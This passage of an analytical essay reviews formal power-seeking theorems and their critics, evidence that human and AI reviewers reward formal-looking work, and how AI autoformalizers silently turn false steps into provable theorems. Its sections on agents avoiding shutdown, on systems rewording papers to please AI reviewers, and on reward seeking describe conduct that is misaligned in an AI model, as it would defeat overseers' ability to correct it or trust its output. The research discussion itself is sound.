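A corollary applies this to a single state in which an agent can remain forever. If the world contains other such states, at least as many of the rearrangements favour settling elsewhere as favour settling in that one. Designers often represent shutdown as a state that the agent can't leave, so an agent that will settle elsewhere must avoid it altogether. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them, if they could. The corollary implies much less about ordinary states, because an agent can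 pass through one without settling there, as a robot might cross the middle of a room.

This does more than restate the definition of POWER, because the action that gives more POWER is not always the better one. Suppose a traveller wants to settle in the best of three places, an inn, a farm or a village. One road leads to the inn and then to a crossroads, where the traveller can go on to the farm or the village. Another road leads straight to the crossroads. The inn gives three options and the crossroads two, so their POWER is 3/4 and 2/3. But going to the inn is a detour unless it is the best of the three places, so the direct road is better two times out of three. Turner and colleagues used a similar example, with the same numbers, to prove that seeking POWER is not always optimal.

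### What the counting leaves out

Designers of real AI systems don't choose rewards by shuffling them. If they want the robot in the table to shut down, they will pick one of the top two rows, regardless of the other four. Turner and colleagues warn in a footnote that some arrangements may be more likely than others. They also grant that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking.

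Turner defended the counting with an analogy. Suppose we had good reason to think that typing random strings into a computer would usually make it explode. A student about to type a thesis shouldn't be reassured that a thesis isn't a random string, at least until someone knows what causes the explosions. This is a good argument for caution, but the student still doesn't know how likely the computer is to explode, just as we can't tell from a count of arrangements how likely a real system is to resist shutdown.

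The 2021 theorems are also about optimal policies, but a trained system has whatever policy its training produced. Turner and colleagues wrote that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They expected the main conclusions to generalize.

### Retargetable decision-makers

Turner and Tadepalli removed the requirement that the agent be optimal. They consider any procedure that uses a setting, such as a reward function, to choose between two sets of outcomes, A and B. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if each setting that favours A has rearrangements that favour B. If every setting that favours A has n such rearrangements, and no two of these settings share any, then at least n times as many of a setting's rearrangements favour B as favour A.

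The robot's table illustrates the proof on a small scale. Two rows favour shutting down. In each, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for either the kitchen or the study gives a row that favours staying on. The four resulting rows are all different, so n is 2, and four rows favour staying on while two favour shutting down.

Many procedures that aren't optimal meet the condition. One is a six-position dial that selects A in position 1 and B in every other position. Another is an agent that picks one of Pac-Man's three outcomes at random and so survives two times out of three. A procedure that always selects A does not meet the condition.

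The theorem applies to any two sets A and B, and POWER does not appear in it. The random agent counts as a decision-maker that "tends to seek power", although it seeks nothing. Turner and Tadepalli call the tendency power-seeking because, in their examples, an agent must stay alive to reach the larger set, and a living agent has more options than a dead one. The connection with power now depends on how someone interprets A and B, and the proof doesn't support that interpretation.

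The result also depends on whether one rearranges scores attached to moves or rewards attached to final states. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts on a platform with five possible moves. If every move except climbing down a ladder leads to death, an agent that chooses by move scores usually dies, because the ladder has the highest score in only one in five arrangements, while an agent that chooses by final-state rewards usually climbs down and lives. Turner and Tadepalli point out this difference themselves. They consider agents that people can retarget between final outcomes more worrying, but also more useful.

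In an online discussion, Turner agreed that instrumental convergence might disappear if someone picked goals at random from all the ways of scoring a complete history of the world. Some of these goals reward immediate shutdown, and every behaviour is optimal under at least one of them. He expected instrumental convergence to hold for the reward functions people are likely to write, which are fairly simple and reward the same things repeatedly.

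Turner and Tadepalli also used Montezuma's Revenge to discuss training. DQN, a 2015 learning algorithm, never left the first room, so no change to the rewards could have produced an agent that did. A better algorithm might also explore the next three rooms, which contain a sword, while the first room contains only a key. The trained agent may then stay in the first room if the key is worth more than the sword, but swapping the two values makes it go and get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli reasoned that better algorithms are generally easier to retarget in this way, and speculated that, for most settings of the reward, sufficiently advanced training will produce agents that seek power.

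In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár took a further step towards trained agents by considering how they behave in situations they didn't meet in training. Their argument only requires rearranging the rewards for unfamiliar states, which is more realistic than rearranging all of them. But one commenter observed that the argument still depends on the ratio of shutdown states to other states, so a thousand times as many shutdown states would weaken it a thousandfold. Training may also favour some goals over others, which a simple count doesn't reflect.

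### Thorstad's five challenges

Thorstad asks whether power-seeking theorems support the claim that AI systems may soon cause an existential catastrophe. He argues that this requires a very strong version of instrumental convergence, in which a wide range of agents would pursue something like power so far that humanity permanently lost control. He raises five challenges:

- Premise shifting: the theorems establish a different claim from the one that the argument needs.
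- The wise fool: the agents in the models are capable enough to overpower humanity, but too simple to weigh the reasons against doing so.
- Designer neutrality: the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build the agents.
- Threat durability: some of the dangers in the models have simple technical fixes.
- Amorality: the agents lack moral understanding or moral motivation.

Premise shifting and designer neutrality bear most directly on the formal definitions. Thorstad points out that POWER measures how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals, whatever they are. An agent that values being switched off more than anything gains POWER by shutting itself down, which doesn't disempower anyone. He also notes that resistance to shutdown would mainly make a system that already wanted to dominate people harder to stop, and wouldn't explain why a system would want to dominate them.

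Designer neutrality concerns the word "most". An agent in the model acts on the rewards it has, so results for other arrangements of those rewards don't affect its behaviour. What holds for most arrangements matters only if designers or circumstances could easily have produced a different one. Thorstad accepts that choosing the right reward function may be hard, but says this has to be argued for separately. He is right that the theorems don't supply the argument, and Turner and colleagues never claimed they did.

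Threat durability, amorality and the wise fool belong mostly to the wider argument about risk, because even a perfect definition of power would not settle them. But two of Thorstad's examples are also relevant to the counting of permutations. In one, an agent can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Under most permutations of the true moral value function, helping her is not the best option, but nobody would conclude from this that a person with ordinary morals is likely to harm her.

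In the other, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can move around inside Dreamland but can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions make it optimal to enter. For example, if the robot in the table could choose among four standby modes with differently coloured lights, the highest reward would be on one of them in two-thirds of the arrangements, and staying on would be optimal in only a third.

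Turner and colleagues could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the standby modes are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but it gives up the assumption that made the counting possible, that we don't need to know how the agent evaluates different states. Alternatively, they could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could remove the danger by building a Dreamland. This is a strong objection to treating the count as a forecast, but a weaker one to the theorem itself, because the theorem is about options and Dreamland does give the agent more of them.

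The wise fool challenge is partly about how to define an agent. Thorstad thinks reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, captures too little of human thinking to be a good model of something more intelligent than people. The 2022 theorem covers many more kinds of decision-maker, but he notes that Turner and Tadepalli extend it to advanced trained agents only by conjecture. On amorality, he notes that existing systems already reproduce many human moral judgments. He says that whether an advanced system would act on such judgments is a separate question that also needs an argument.

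*Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, gives only limited formal support to Bostrom's thesis. Gallow uses decision theory to ask what an agent would do if somebody picked its desires at random, and finds that it leans towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow also found a tendency to preserve options, but that the results go no further than these three tendencies without more assumptions about the designers. Getting rid of humanity might even reduce an agent's options, because the agent would have fewer others to deal with.

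Gallow used different formal methods from Turner and colleagues but also found a tendency to keep options open. The tendency therefore passes a mild version of Lakatos's "crossroads" test, which suggests that it is not just a product of how Turner and colleagues defined POWER. Neither result shows that agents with random goals would try to take everything they can.

### Which worlds the theorems cover

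One critic, who had spent more than 40 hours reading and discussing the 2021 paper, complained that it never gave a simple description of the MDPs it covers or explained why that set matters. The critic counted about 19 non-trivial definitions in it and thought people should not cite it as a proof of a core argument about AI risk.

The theorems might apply to fewer environments than they seem to. Turner and colleagues used Pac-Man to illustrate their corollary about avoiding a state that the agent can't leave. But if one of the ghosts moves at random, no policy can be certain of ending up in one particular final state, because the ghosts' positions are part of the state. The game then has no exact match between the options that remain after dying and those that remain after surviving, so the corollary doesn't apply. Turner and colleagues mention that irregular randomness can make their condition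 hard to satisfy.

Turner answered that he used the theorems regularly and could nearly always apply them to reason about a new environment, apart from known problems such as agents that can't observe everything. Another researcher agreed that the paper lacked a formal description of the set, but found the general idea intuitive. The theorems cover worlds in which one action leaves more long-run possibilities open than another, and many situations in which people worry about power seem to be like that.

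The intuition may well be right, and a single random ghost doesn't make survival less useful. But if the formal condition fails in a slightly noisy video game, it will probably also fail in the far noisier real world. Anyone who applies the conclusion there is relying on the intuition, which predates the theorem.

The critic also noticed that the claims about resources had become weaker. An early version of the paper contained a theorem that far-sighted optimal agents usually acquire resources. In the published version, Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. They deserve credit for retracting the claim. The published theorems deal with keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and do not establish that optimal agents tend to acquire resources, which matters most to people who fear that machines will take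 over.

### The exchange between Ngo and Turner

In the online discussion, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to studying optimal policies at all. The optimal policy for a human, he wrote, would probably involve being born with unlimited knowledge, which doesn't help predict what people do. He also doubted that training on an arbitrary reward function would produce an agent with ambitious goals. An agent that could already make long-term plans might develop such goals, but a network starting from random weights would probably get stuck at something much simpler.

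Turner gave two reasons for starting with optimal policies. First, researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably approach the optimal policy eventually, although he conceded that the proofs cover simple versions that nobody uses for serious work. Second, he wrote that it was "strictly easier" to theorize about optimal behaviour than about nearly optimal behaviour, and that nobody could hope to understand nearly optimal behaviour without understanding optimal behaviour. The second reason is unusually clear evidence that ease of proof helped determine his definition of an intelligent agent.

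Ngo replied that he knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for the video game StarCraft, but could still say useful things about AlphaStar, an AI system that plays it. Turner compared his own work to physicists who begin by treating a cow as a sphere and add realistic details later. Ngo answered that this model only worked if the cow had infinite weight. He meant that having an optimal policy is like having "a cheat sheet" with the best move for every situation, rather than being extremely skilled, and that the two are similar only in very simple cases. On this view, Turner had modelled a different phenomenon, so adding details would not make the model realistic.

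Turner then argued that his theory could rule out some behavior even if it couldn't predict exactly what a clever agent would do. He didn't know how the chess champion Garry Kasparov would open a game, but he was sure that Kasparov wouldn't let him win in two moves. Similarly, if people can see that an agent could achieve most goals more easily by staying on, a superintelligent agent can see it too. This is his best argument, because it doesn't require the agent to be perfect. It does require the agent to have goals that shutdown would frustrate, and Ngo questioned that assumption. He suggested that it might be easy for neural networks to learn rules of conduct and hard for them to learn to pursue outcomes, in which case agents trained on almost any reward function might do well without seeking power.

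Turner later added a note to the discussion saying that Ngo had been "very right" to call the focus on optimal policies misguided, and that not listening had been a serious error which made his own work much less useful. He had also changed his mind about reward, arguing in 2022 that trained systems usually don't try to get it. During training, reward strengthens some of the network's tendencies and weakens others, and the resulting system may pursue something else or have no clear goal. If so, counting reward functions doesn't count the goals a system might have.

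Turner's acceptance of the criticism does not prove it was correct. The simplified model did lead to the 2022 theorem, which does not assume optimal policies, and this supports defending the model as a first step. But applying that theorem still requires someone to specify which settings to rearrange, and Ngo's question about what training actually produces remains open.

Turner still finds the mathematics beautiful and defends part of the work. He thinks the theorems may apply to the internal goals a system uses to plan, even though they don't show what a reward function will lead to. He has also said that the 2022 results are informative about decision-makers that care about outcomes, such as how many diamonds a decision leads to. He prefers the 2022 paper to the earlier one because it might apply to realistic agents, but he was reluctant to publicize it because he thought it would reinforce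 mistaken ideas about utility maximization.

### Disputes about the informal thesis

Some recent critics have examined Bostrom's own wording instead of the theorems. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that his reasoning needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. It considers two accounts, one based on probability and one on how well an action fits with a goal, and concludes that neither supports the dangerous version of the thesis.

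*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) rejects the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals. It argues that an agent that gives up a goal doesn't fail to take the means to any goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. Suppose a keen chess player takes a pill that ends his interest in chess. Afterwards he stops playing, but he isn't neglecting anything he wants. One possible reply is that he still wanted to win at chess when he decided to take the pill. Gallow found that agents with random desires lean towards keeping them, so the two studies seem to conflict. The conflict may depend on when a rational agent has to serve its goals, which Bostrom's thesis doesn't specify.

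## How readers, reviewers and AI judges respond to formal-looking work

Turner said he stayed with theorems partly because proving them felt good. Authors also have a reason to choose definitions that yield theorems if reviewers think better of a paper for containing one. Testing whether formality itself earns approval requires making a piece of work look more formal without changing its content. Most of the evidence instead compares papers that differ in both formality and content.

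### The nonsense math experiment

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, changed only, or almost only, the appearance of the work. Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, thought people there sometimes used mathematics to look impressive or mistook the properties of a model for properties of the world. He paid 200 American adults with a master's degree or doctorate 50 cents each to rate the quality of the research in two abstracts from 0 to 100. Both abstracts came from well-cited papers, one about how people on an island in the Torres Strait share food and the other about how a criminal record affects job seekers.

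Eriksson added a sentence about a mathematical model of "sequential effects" to the end of one abstract, chosen at random for each participant. The sentence included an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for.

On average, participants rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher. The effect was small, about a fifth of the standard deviation of 21 points, and it depended on what they had studied.

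| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

People with degrees in mathematics, science or technology did not rate the work higher because of the equation. Eriksson also found no significant effect among people with medical degrees, but that group had only 16 people, too few to tell. Participants who had read over 100 research reports were at least as impressed by the equation as those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson warned that something other than mathematical training might explain the difference between fields.

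The added sentence also claimed that the researchers had developed a model, so some participants may have rewarded the apparent extra work rather than the symbols. A third version that made the same claim in plain words would have separated these two explanations. The participants were online workers who spent about five minutes on the task, while a reviewer usually has the whole paper and more time.

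### Equations and citations

Readers can admire a paper without using it. In *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, Fawcett and Higginson (2012) measured use by citations. They counted the equations in all 649 papers that three leading journals of ecology and evolution published in 1998, and how often other researchers had cited each paper by 2011.

After controlling for journal and paper length, Fawcett and Higginson found that each additional equation per page in the main text was associated with 28% fewer citations. By this estimate, a paper that would otherwise get 45 citations, about the average, would get 32 with one more equation per page and 23 with two more. Equations in an appendix showed no such association. The drop came from non-theoretical papers, which gave 35% fewer citations for each additional equation per page. Theoretical papers, identified by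 the word "model" in the title or abstract, cited equation-heavy papers about as often as others, and more often when those papers were long.

Other researchers disputed the result. Gibbons (2012) repeated the analysis, allowing the effect to differ between the three journals, and found that citations rose with the density of equations in one of them, *The American Naturalist*. Kollmer and colleagues (2015), in *Are physicists afraid of mathematics?*, found no clear trend in the biology data when they counted citations from all papers together. They noted that two papers in the sample had about 300 citations each despite having 1.9 and 2.7 equations per page. They also found no significant effect of equations on citations in about 2,000 articles from *Physical Review Letters*.

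Higginson and Fawcett (2016), in *Statistical Analysis of the Effect of Equations on Citations*, then analysed the same physics articles with a method suited to data in which a few papers get most of the citations. They found 6% fewer citations for each additional equation per page. Their university, the University of Exeter, said in *Even physicists are "afraid" of mathematics* that poor mathematical training is not the reason. Still, the decrease is much smaller among physicists than among biologists, which would make sense if it depends on how comfortable readers are with equations. Citation counts can't show whether the equations or the theoretical subject put readers off.

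The citation studies are consistent with Eriksson's experiment, because readers can be impressed by a paper they can't follow and still not build on it. Reviewers and grant committees have to score work they may never use. If formality gets undeserved credit anywhere, it is probably from people judging work outside their own training. A theorem about shutdown or power would then impress policymakers more than it impresses other theorists.

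### What "mathiness" means

In *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015), the economist Paul Romer gave the name "mathiness" to mathematics that impresses readers without informing them. Mathiness mixes words and symbols as real theory does, but leaves "ample room for slippage" between them. Romer's example of good practice was Robert Solow's 1956 theory of growth, in which the word "capital" stands for both one variable in the equations and the machines and buildings that people can observe.

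Romer contrasted Solow's "capital" with "location", an input to production that Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott introduced in 2010. Location has no unit and refers to nothing observable. McGrattan and Prescott assumed that a country's supply of it is proportional to its population, and Romer asked whether a 70-year-old retiree adds as much location as a five-year-old. Economists who study geography had already given the word an exact meaning, but the new equations did not use it. In the village example, people could see that mean income was an unfaithful definition of typical income, but nobody can check whether "location" is faithful, because it isn't clear what it is supposed to match.

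Another of Romer's examples shows how a convenient calculation can support a misleading claim. In a 2014 model by Robert Lucas and Benjamin Moll, growth settles at a positive rate if knowledge is distributed in a particular way at the start. This assumption is hard to justify, so they offered an alternative in which knowledge is limited at the start and new knowledge arrives very rarely. They called the two versions observationally equivalent. Romer accepted that the alternative economy eventually grows at the same rate. But the rarer the arrivals, the longer this takes, so growth may still be close to zero at any date anyone could observe. The two versions match only if one first lets time run on forever and then makes the arrivals rarer, while the reverse order gives zero growth.

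Romer feared that mathiness would drive out real theory, much as bad used cars can drive out good ones. Buyers who can't tell a sound car from a faulty one pay less for both, so the owners of sound cars stop selling. Similarly, readers who have wasted time on mathiness stop working through anyone's equations, and authors then stop trying to get them right. Romer cited a proof in a 2009 paper by Lucas as a sign that this had begun. The proof requires a fraction to be less than 1, but a formula on the same page implies it is greater than 1. Romer considered this an ordinary slip, but colleagues, reviewers and editors had all missed it.

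Most of Romer's targets defended an approach to growth theory that competed with his own, so his cases are not a neutral sample. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, tried to avoid this problem by including their own papers among those they criticized. They used the term "mathiness" for mathematics that "obfuscates or impresses rather than clarifies". When Lipton was a doctoral student, an experienced colleague told him that his paper needed more equations. The colleague didn't approve of adding equations for this reason, but thought reviewers took them as a sign of technical depth even when they were hard to decipher.

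Lipton and Steinhardt use the term "spurious theorems" for theorems that lend authority to claims they don't support. One of their examples is in the paper that introduced Adam, a method for adjusting a neural network's weights during training. The paper reports experiments in which Adam works well, and adds a theorem that it converges on convex problems, which are shaped like a bowl with a single lowest level. Neural networks aren't convex, so the theorem did not cover Adam's main use. Other researchers later showed that the proof was wrong, but this gave no reason to doubt the experiments.

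Romer, Lipton and Steinhardt all argued from selected cases. Later researchers have measured how mathematics correlates with success, mostly at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference that releases both rejected and accepted submissions. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) found that submissions with proofs scored higher than those without in every year from 2020 to 2026. In nine areas they describe as theory-oriented, papers with proofs had acceptance rates 11 to 15 percentage points higher.

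Konan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *PaperScorer*, found a weaker link between mathematical notation and acceptance when they considered many features at once, including a paper's length, references and figures. Their estimates imply that if an average paper has a 50% chance of acceptance, one with notation one standard deviation denser than average has a 51.5% chance at ICLR and about a 55% chance in a larger collection of machine learning papers from a public preprint server. A paper one standard deviation longer than average has about a 62% chance in both. For the larger collection, they had to infer rejections from a paper's absence from the conference's proceedings.

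These numbers are consistent with a bias toward formality, but they don't establish one. People who can write proofs may also do better research in other ways, and reviewers in theoretical areas reasonably expect proofs. Jung, Pyeon and Heo (2025), in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, studied more than 28,000 ICLR submissions and found that clearer writing was also associated with acceptance, which is some evidence against the idea that reviewers reward obscurity. None of these studies measures mathiness, the loose connection between words and symbols. A program that counts proofs or symbols can't distinguish Solow's equations from a spurious theorem.

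### Language models as reviewers

Romer worried about mathiness partly because it is easy to produce, and language models have since made formal-looking text much easier to write. Huang and colleagues estimate that AI systems generated 17.6% of the proof passages in mathematics preprints in August 2026, up from almost none before 2023. These proofs may be sound, but readers can't easily tell that AI wrote them. Pangram 4, a leading commercial detector, flagged 69% of the ordinary prose that advanced models had written for the study, but only 32% of their proofs.

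The language models that people use to judge research are often generous. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) compared reviews of ICLR papers by people and by language models. Phrases such as "highly recommend" and "significant contribution" appeared in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, 21 of 50 by a Qwen model and 16 of 50 by a GPT model, compared with 44 of 192 human reviews. In the experiments in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), the models' ratings were closest to people's for papers that people rated highly, and more inflated for papers that people rated as middling or poor.

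How often a model accepts papers depends heavily on how researchers ask and what they show it. Konan and colleagues asked several models to accept or reject ICLR papers, half of which the conference had accepted. GPT-5.5 accepted 74% of them when given images of the pages, 50% when given only the text, and 10% when working as a coding agent that could open both. Its accuracy was between 55% and 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

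Human decisions are also an unreliable standard. In 2014 and 2021, the organizers of NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, sent some submissions to two separate committees. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A model that perfectly predicted human decisions would therefore reproduce a good deal of noise, along with any biases the reviewers share.

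The evidence on whether AI reviewers favour mathematics is thinner. *PRAIB* (2026) covers the related question of how often they discuss it. Its researchers measured the share of reviews that engaged substantively with equations or formal results:

| Reviewer | Share of reviews |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.8% |
| Qwen | 68.6% |
| Human reviewers | 42.7% |
| Gemma | 32.9% |
| DeepSeek | 28.6% |

There is no general tendency, and the two models that discussed mathematics most could be using it to find errors as easily as to award credit. The researchers were hopeful that such models might notice formal structures that people overlook. But they measured only attention, and a reviewer who reads a theorem closely might well conclude that it has nothing to do with the paper's claims.

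*LLM-REVal* (2025) reports the experiment closest to Eriksson's. After noticing that AI reviewers preferred papers written by language models, the researchers had a model rephrase human-written papers, paragraph by paragraph, without changing the content. The more of a paper the model had rephrased, the higher the AI reviewers' scores. This is good evidence that style alone can raise a score, so a system trained to please such reviewers could gain by rewording its papers instead of improving them. But the researchers changed sentences rather than theorems, and the models may prefer prose like their own. Rephrasing made the papers more like AI-written ones in most of the language features the researchers measured.

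Models trained on human approval can also pick up on how work looks. Konan and colleagues trained a judge only on ICLR papers and the conference's decisions, and it predicted 68.3% of decisions correctly from images of the pages. They then shrank all the pages of each paper into a single image. A model that could read about 80% of the text in the full-size pages could read only about 30% in the shrunken ones, but a judge trained on the shrunken images still got 66.1% of decisions right. The judge seems to rely heavily on layout, figures and the general look of a paper, though Konan and colleagues note that they can't separate the effect of these from that of the words that remained legible. Neat pages may also be a fair sign of careful work, in which case a judge that relies on them will do well until authors learn to make careless work look neat.

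None of these studies of AI reviewers adds or removes a theorem while keeping the rest of the paper the same, so they don't isolate the effect of formality. A test could use three versions of each paper: the original, one with an added theorem that is irrelevant to the main claim, and one that makes the same irrelevant point in plain words. If AI reviewers scored the theorem version above the plain-words version, they would be rewarding the formal appearance. The added theorem should be true and have a valid proof. Otherwise a reviewer might mark the paper down for the error, and the test would miss the harder case of correct but irrelevant mathematics.

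## What AI systems prove when correctness is checked and meaning is not

An AI system that misreads a question, or mistranslates it into a formal language, may unintentionally prove a true theorem that answers a different question. Checking the proof does not reveal the mistake, because it is in the theorem's statement or in a definition that the statement uses.

Suppose someone claims that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x + 2) = 51. The claim is false, because 3^(x + 2) = 9 × 3^x = 45. An AI system translates the claim for the proof assistant Lean, but makes x a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) instead of a real number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, since 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the translated claim has a valid proof. The same argument works with any number in place of 51.

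### False claims that become true theorems

Kimina, a model built to translate mathematics into Lean, made this mistake in a test of autoformalization, the machine translation of mathematics from ordinary language into a proof assistant's language. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) took 12,784 steps from solutions that people had already checked, ranging from school word problems to olympiad questions. They made a false version of each step, for example by changing a number or an operator. Eight AI systems translated both versions, and a proving program tried to prove or disprove each translation. Three language models judged that about 98% of the altered steps were false, so a proof of an altered step is strong evidence that the translation changed its meaning.

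Cornish and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a translation can be unfaithful:

- Error induction: a true step becomes a false statement.
- Silent correction: a false step becomes a true statement.
- Semantic drift: the translation is true or false as it should be, but it means something else.

Their examples of false steps that became provable include:

| System | False step | Lean statement | Why it is provable |
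|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 1/(n² + 5n + 4) = 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)) | The same equation, for natural numbers n | Both sides equal 0 |
| Qwen Plus | Three equations for the logarithms of x, y and z, one with the wrong total | Some numbers a, b and c satisfy the three equations | Such numbers exist whatever the totals are |
| GPT-5.2 | A line segment is 12 units long (it is 13) | 12 = 12 | Every number equals itself |
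| Claude Opus 4.7 | Change = amount paid + total cost | If change = amount paid + total cost, then change = amount paid + total cost | The statement assumes its own conclusion |

The equation in the top row shows how a familiar symbol can have an unfamiliar definition. When n is 1, its two sides are 1/10 and 1/12, so it is false in ordinary arithmetic. But Lean defines division of natural numbers as rounding down, so both sides are 0. The formula looks the same in Lean as on paper, and a reader who doesn't know how Lean defines division would approve it.

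The translation of the three logarithm equations no longer requires a, b and c to be the logarithms of x, y and z. Dropping a condition makes it easier to prove that something exists, since more things qualify, but harder to prove a claim about every case. Herald, another specialized translator, had to formalize the fact that the cubes of the three roots of a certain equation add up to 3. It left out the equation and kept only the condition that the three numbers multiply to 1. The numbers 1, −1 and −1 meet that condition, but their cubes add up to −1, so the program disproved the translation. This test counted that as an error by the translator. If the task had been to prove or disprove an open conjecture, the same counterexample would have looked like a solution.

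All four specialized translators often turned false steps into provable statements. Goedel, the best of the four at translating true steps, was also the most likely to do this on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues think this is probably because training such systems to produce correct Lean proofs teaches them to write provable statements rather than accurate ones. When the researchers altered steps with simple text rules instead of a language model, Goedel turned another 9 to 11% of the false steps in the harder sets into provable statements. They suggest this was because the cruder errors were easier to recognize and correct.

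The four general-purpose models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus) silently corrected errors much less often. They are far larger than the specialized translators and were also told to translate mathematical errors exactly as written, which may account for some of the difference. Someone who asks a model to translate a proof may not think to give that instruction.

The benchmark can show that a translator is unfaithful, but a perfect score doesn't prove that the translator is faithful. A translator that wrote "0 = 0" for every true step and "0 = 1" for every false one would get a perfect score. The method also requires knowing in advance which steps are true. Nobody knows this about an open problem, so a proof of a mistranslated conjecture would not stand out as a mistake.

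### The Erdős problems

Google DeepMind met this difficulty when it tried to solve open problems in bulk. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website of more than a thousand problems posed or popularized by Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century. In December 2025, DeepMind used Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model, to attempt all 700 problems that the site then listed as open. Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary language and checks them with a language model, which narrowed the results to 212 answers that might be correct.

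Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report what happened when mathematicians graded those answers. They set aside 12 as ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended, and reached a verdict on the other 200:

| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended problem | 50 | 25% |
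| Correct answer to the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the 63 technically correct answers, Feng and colleagues call 50 mathematically vacuous because Aletheia had interpreted the problems in ways Erdős didn't intend. The reinterpreted problems often had trivial solutions.

They give two explanations. Some statements were faulty before Aletheia saw them, because Erdős or the website had left something out or written it down wrongly. More often, a technical term had several accepted meanings, and nobody had told Aletheia which one Bloom's site used. For example, the convolution of two functions f and g at 6 can mean the sum of f(a) × g(b) over pairs of numbers that add up to 6, such as 2 and 4, or over pairs whose product is 6, such as 2 and 3. Both definitions are standard, and a problem that is hard with one may be easy with the other.

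The study provides no evidence that Aletheia picked easy readings in order to get credit. Alignment researchers call such behaviour reward seeking, meaning that a system pursues whatever earns it a high score instead of what its makers want. Aletheia did not have the site's conventions, so it could not have knowingly ignored them, and a human mathematician with the same information could have made the same mistakes. To show reward seeking, researchers would have to supply the right definitions and find that the system still chose an easier reading.

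The verifier's selection could have produced these numbers without any preference for easy problems. Suppose an agent accidentally misreads 100 of the 700 problems, and half of the misread versions are easy enough for it to solve. If it solves only 2% of the 600 problems it reads correctly, it has 50 correct answers to the wrong problems and 12 to the right ones. A verifier that looks only for errors in the proof will pass all 62. The harder the real problems are, the larger the share of misreadings among the answers that pass.

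Such mistakes can be hard to find, as problem 75 on Bloom's website shows. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and its chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to give every two joined points different colours. The problem is to find a graph whose chromatic number is ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, but whose finite parts all contain many points with no lines between them. Aletheia solved the problem as listed, and another internal model solved a stronger version. The team then learned from outside experts that the intended problem also required the graph to have only ℵ₁ points. The other model's solution used a larger graph. The website's statement was an accurate copy of one in a 1995 paper by Erdős, who had left out the condition there but had stated the problem correctly in two other papers.

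No proof assistant would have detected the missing condition, and comparing the formal statement with the website's would not have revealed it either, because the two agreed. The experts found the mistake because they knew what the question was for. Feng and colleagues write that the longest and hardest part of the project was finding out whether solutions already existed and whether they addressed the intended problem.

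The 13 answers that did address it were also less impressive than they sound. For five of them, Aletheia had found a published solution that the website hadn't listed, and the team later found published solutions for four more. The remaining four seemed to be new, but the team's experts thought none of them would make a research paper on its own. Feng and colleagues published the failures along with the successes, so readers can work out these proportions, which they can't do from announcements of single solved problems.

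### How Epoch's benchmark protects its statements

The same words can lead to opposite answers even when people formalize the problem first. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an agent searched for Lean proofs of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and settled nine of them. The nine came from seven problems, of which Adamczewski and Bloom count only four as clearly solved.

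One of the unclear cases depended on the meaning of "density", the share of the natural numbers that belong to a set. This share doesn't always settle on one value. About 11% of the numbers up to 999 begin with the digit 1, but about 56% of those up to 1,999 do, and the share keeps swinging between roughly these values as the limit grows. The set therefore has no exact density, but it has an upper density of about 56% and a lower density of about 11%. For problem 741, the agent disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density. The version with lower density is still open. Bloom's site marks the problem as solved, but a headline could have reported either a proof or a disproof.

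Adamczewski, who works at the research organization Epoch AI, and Bloom built a benchmark from 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. They took 50 of the statements from Formal Conjectures, a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026) report that the library contains 2,615 formal statements, of which 1,029 are open research conjectures. When the library had several versions of a problem, Bloom chose the one that best represented it. When a problem was not well posed, he picked the question that best captured its spirit, usually the hardest. An autoformalization pipeline produced the other 18 statements, and Bloom checked each against the original problem.

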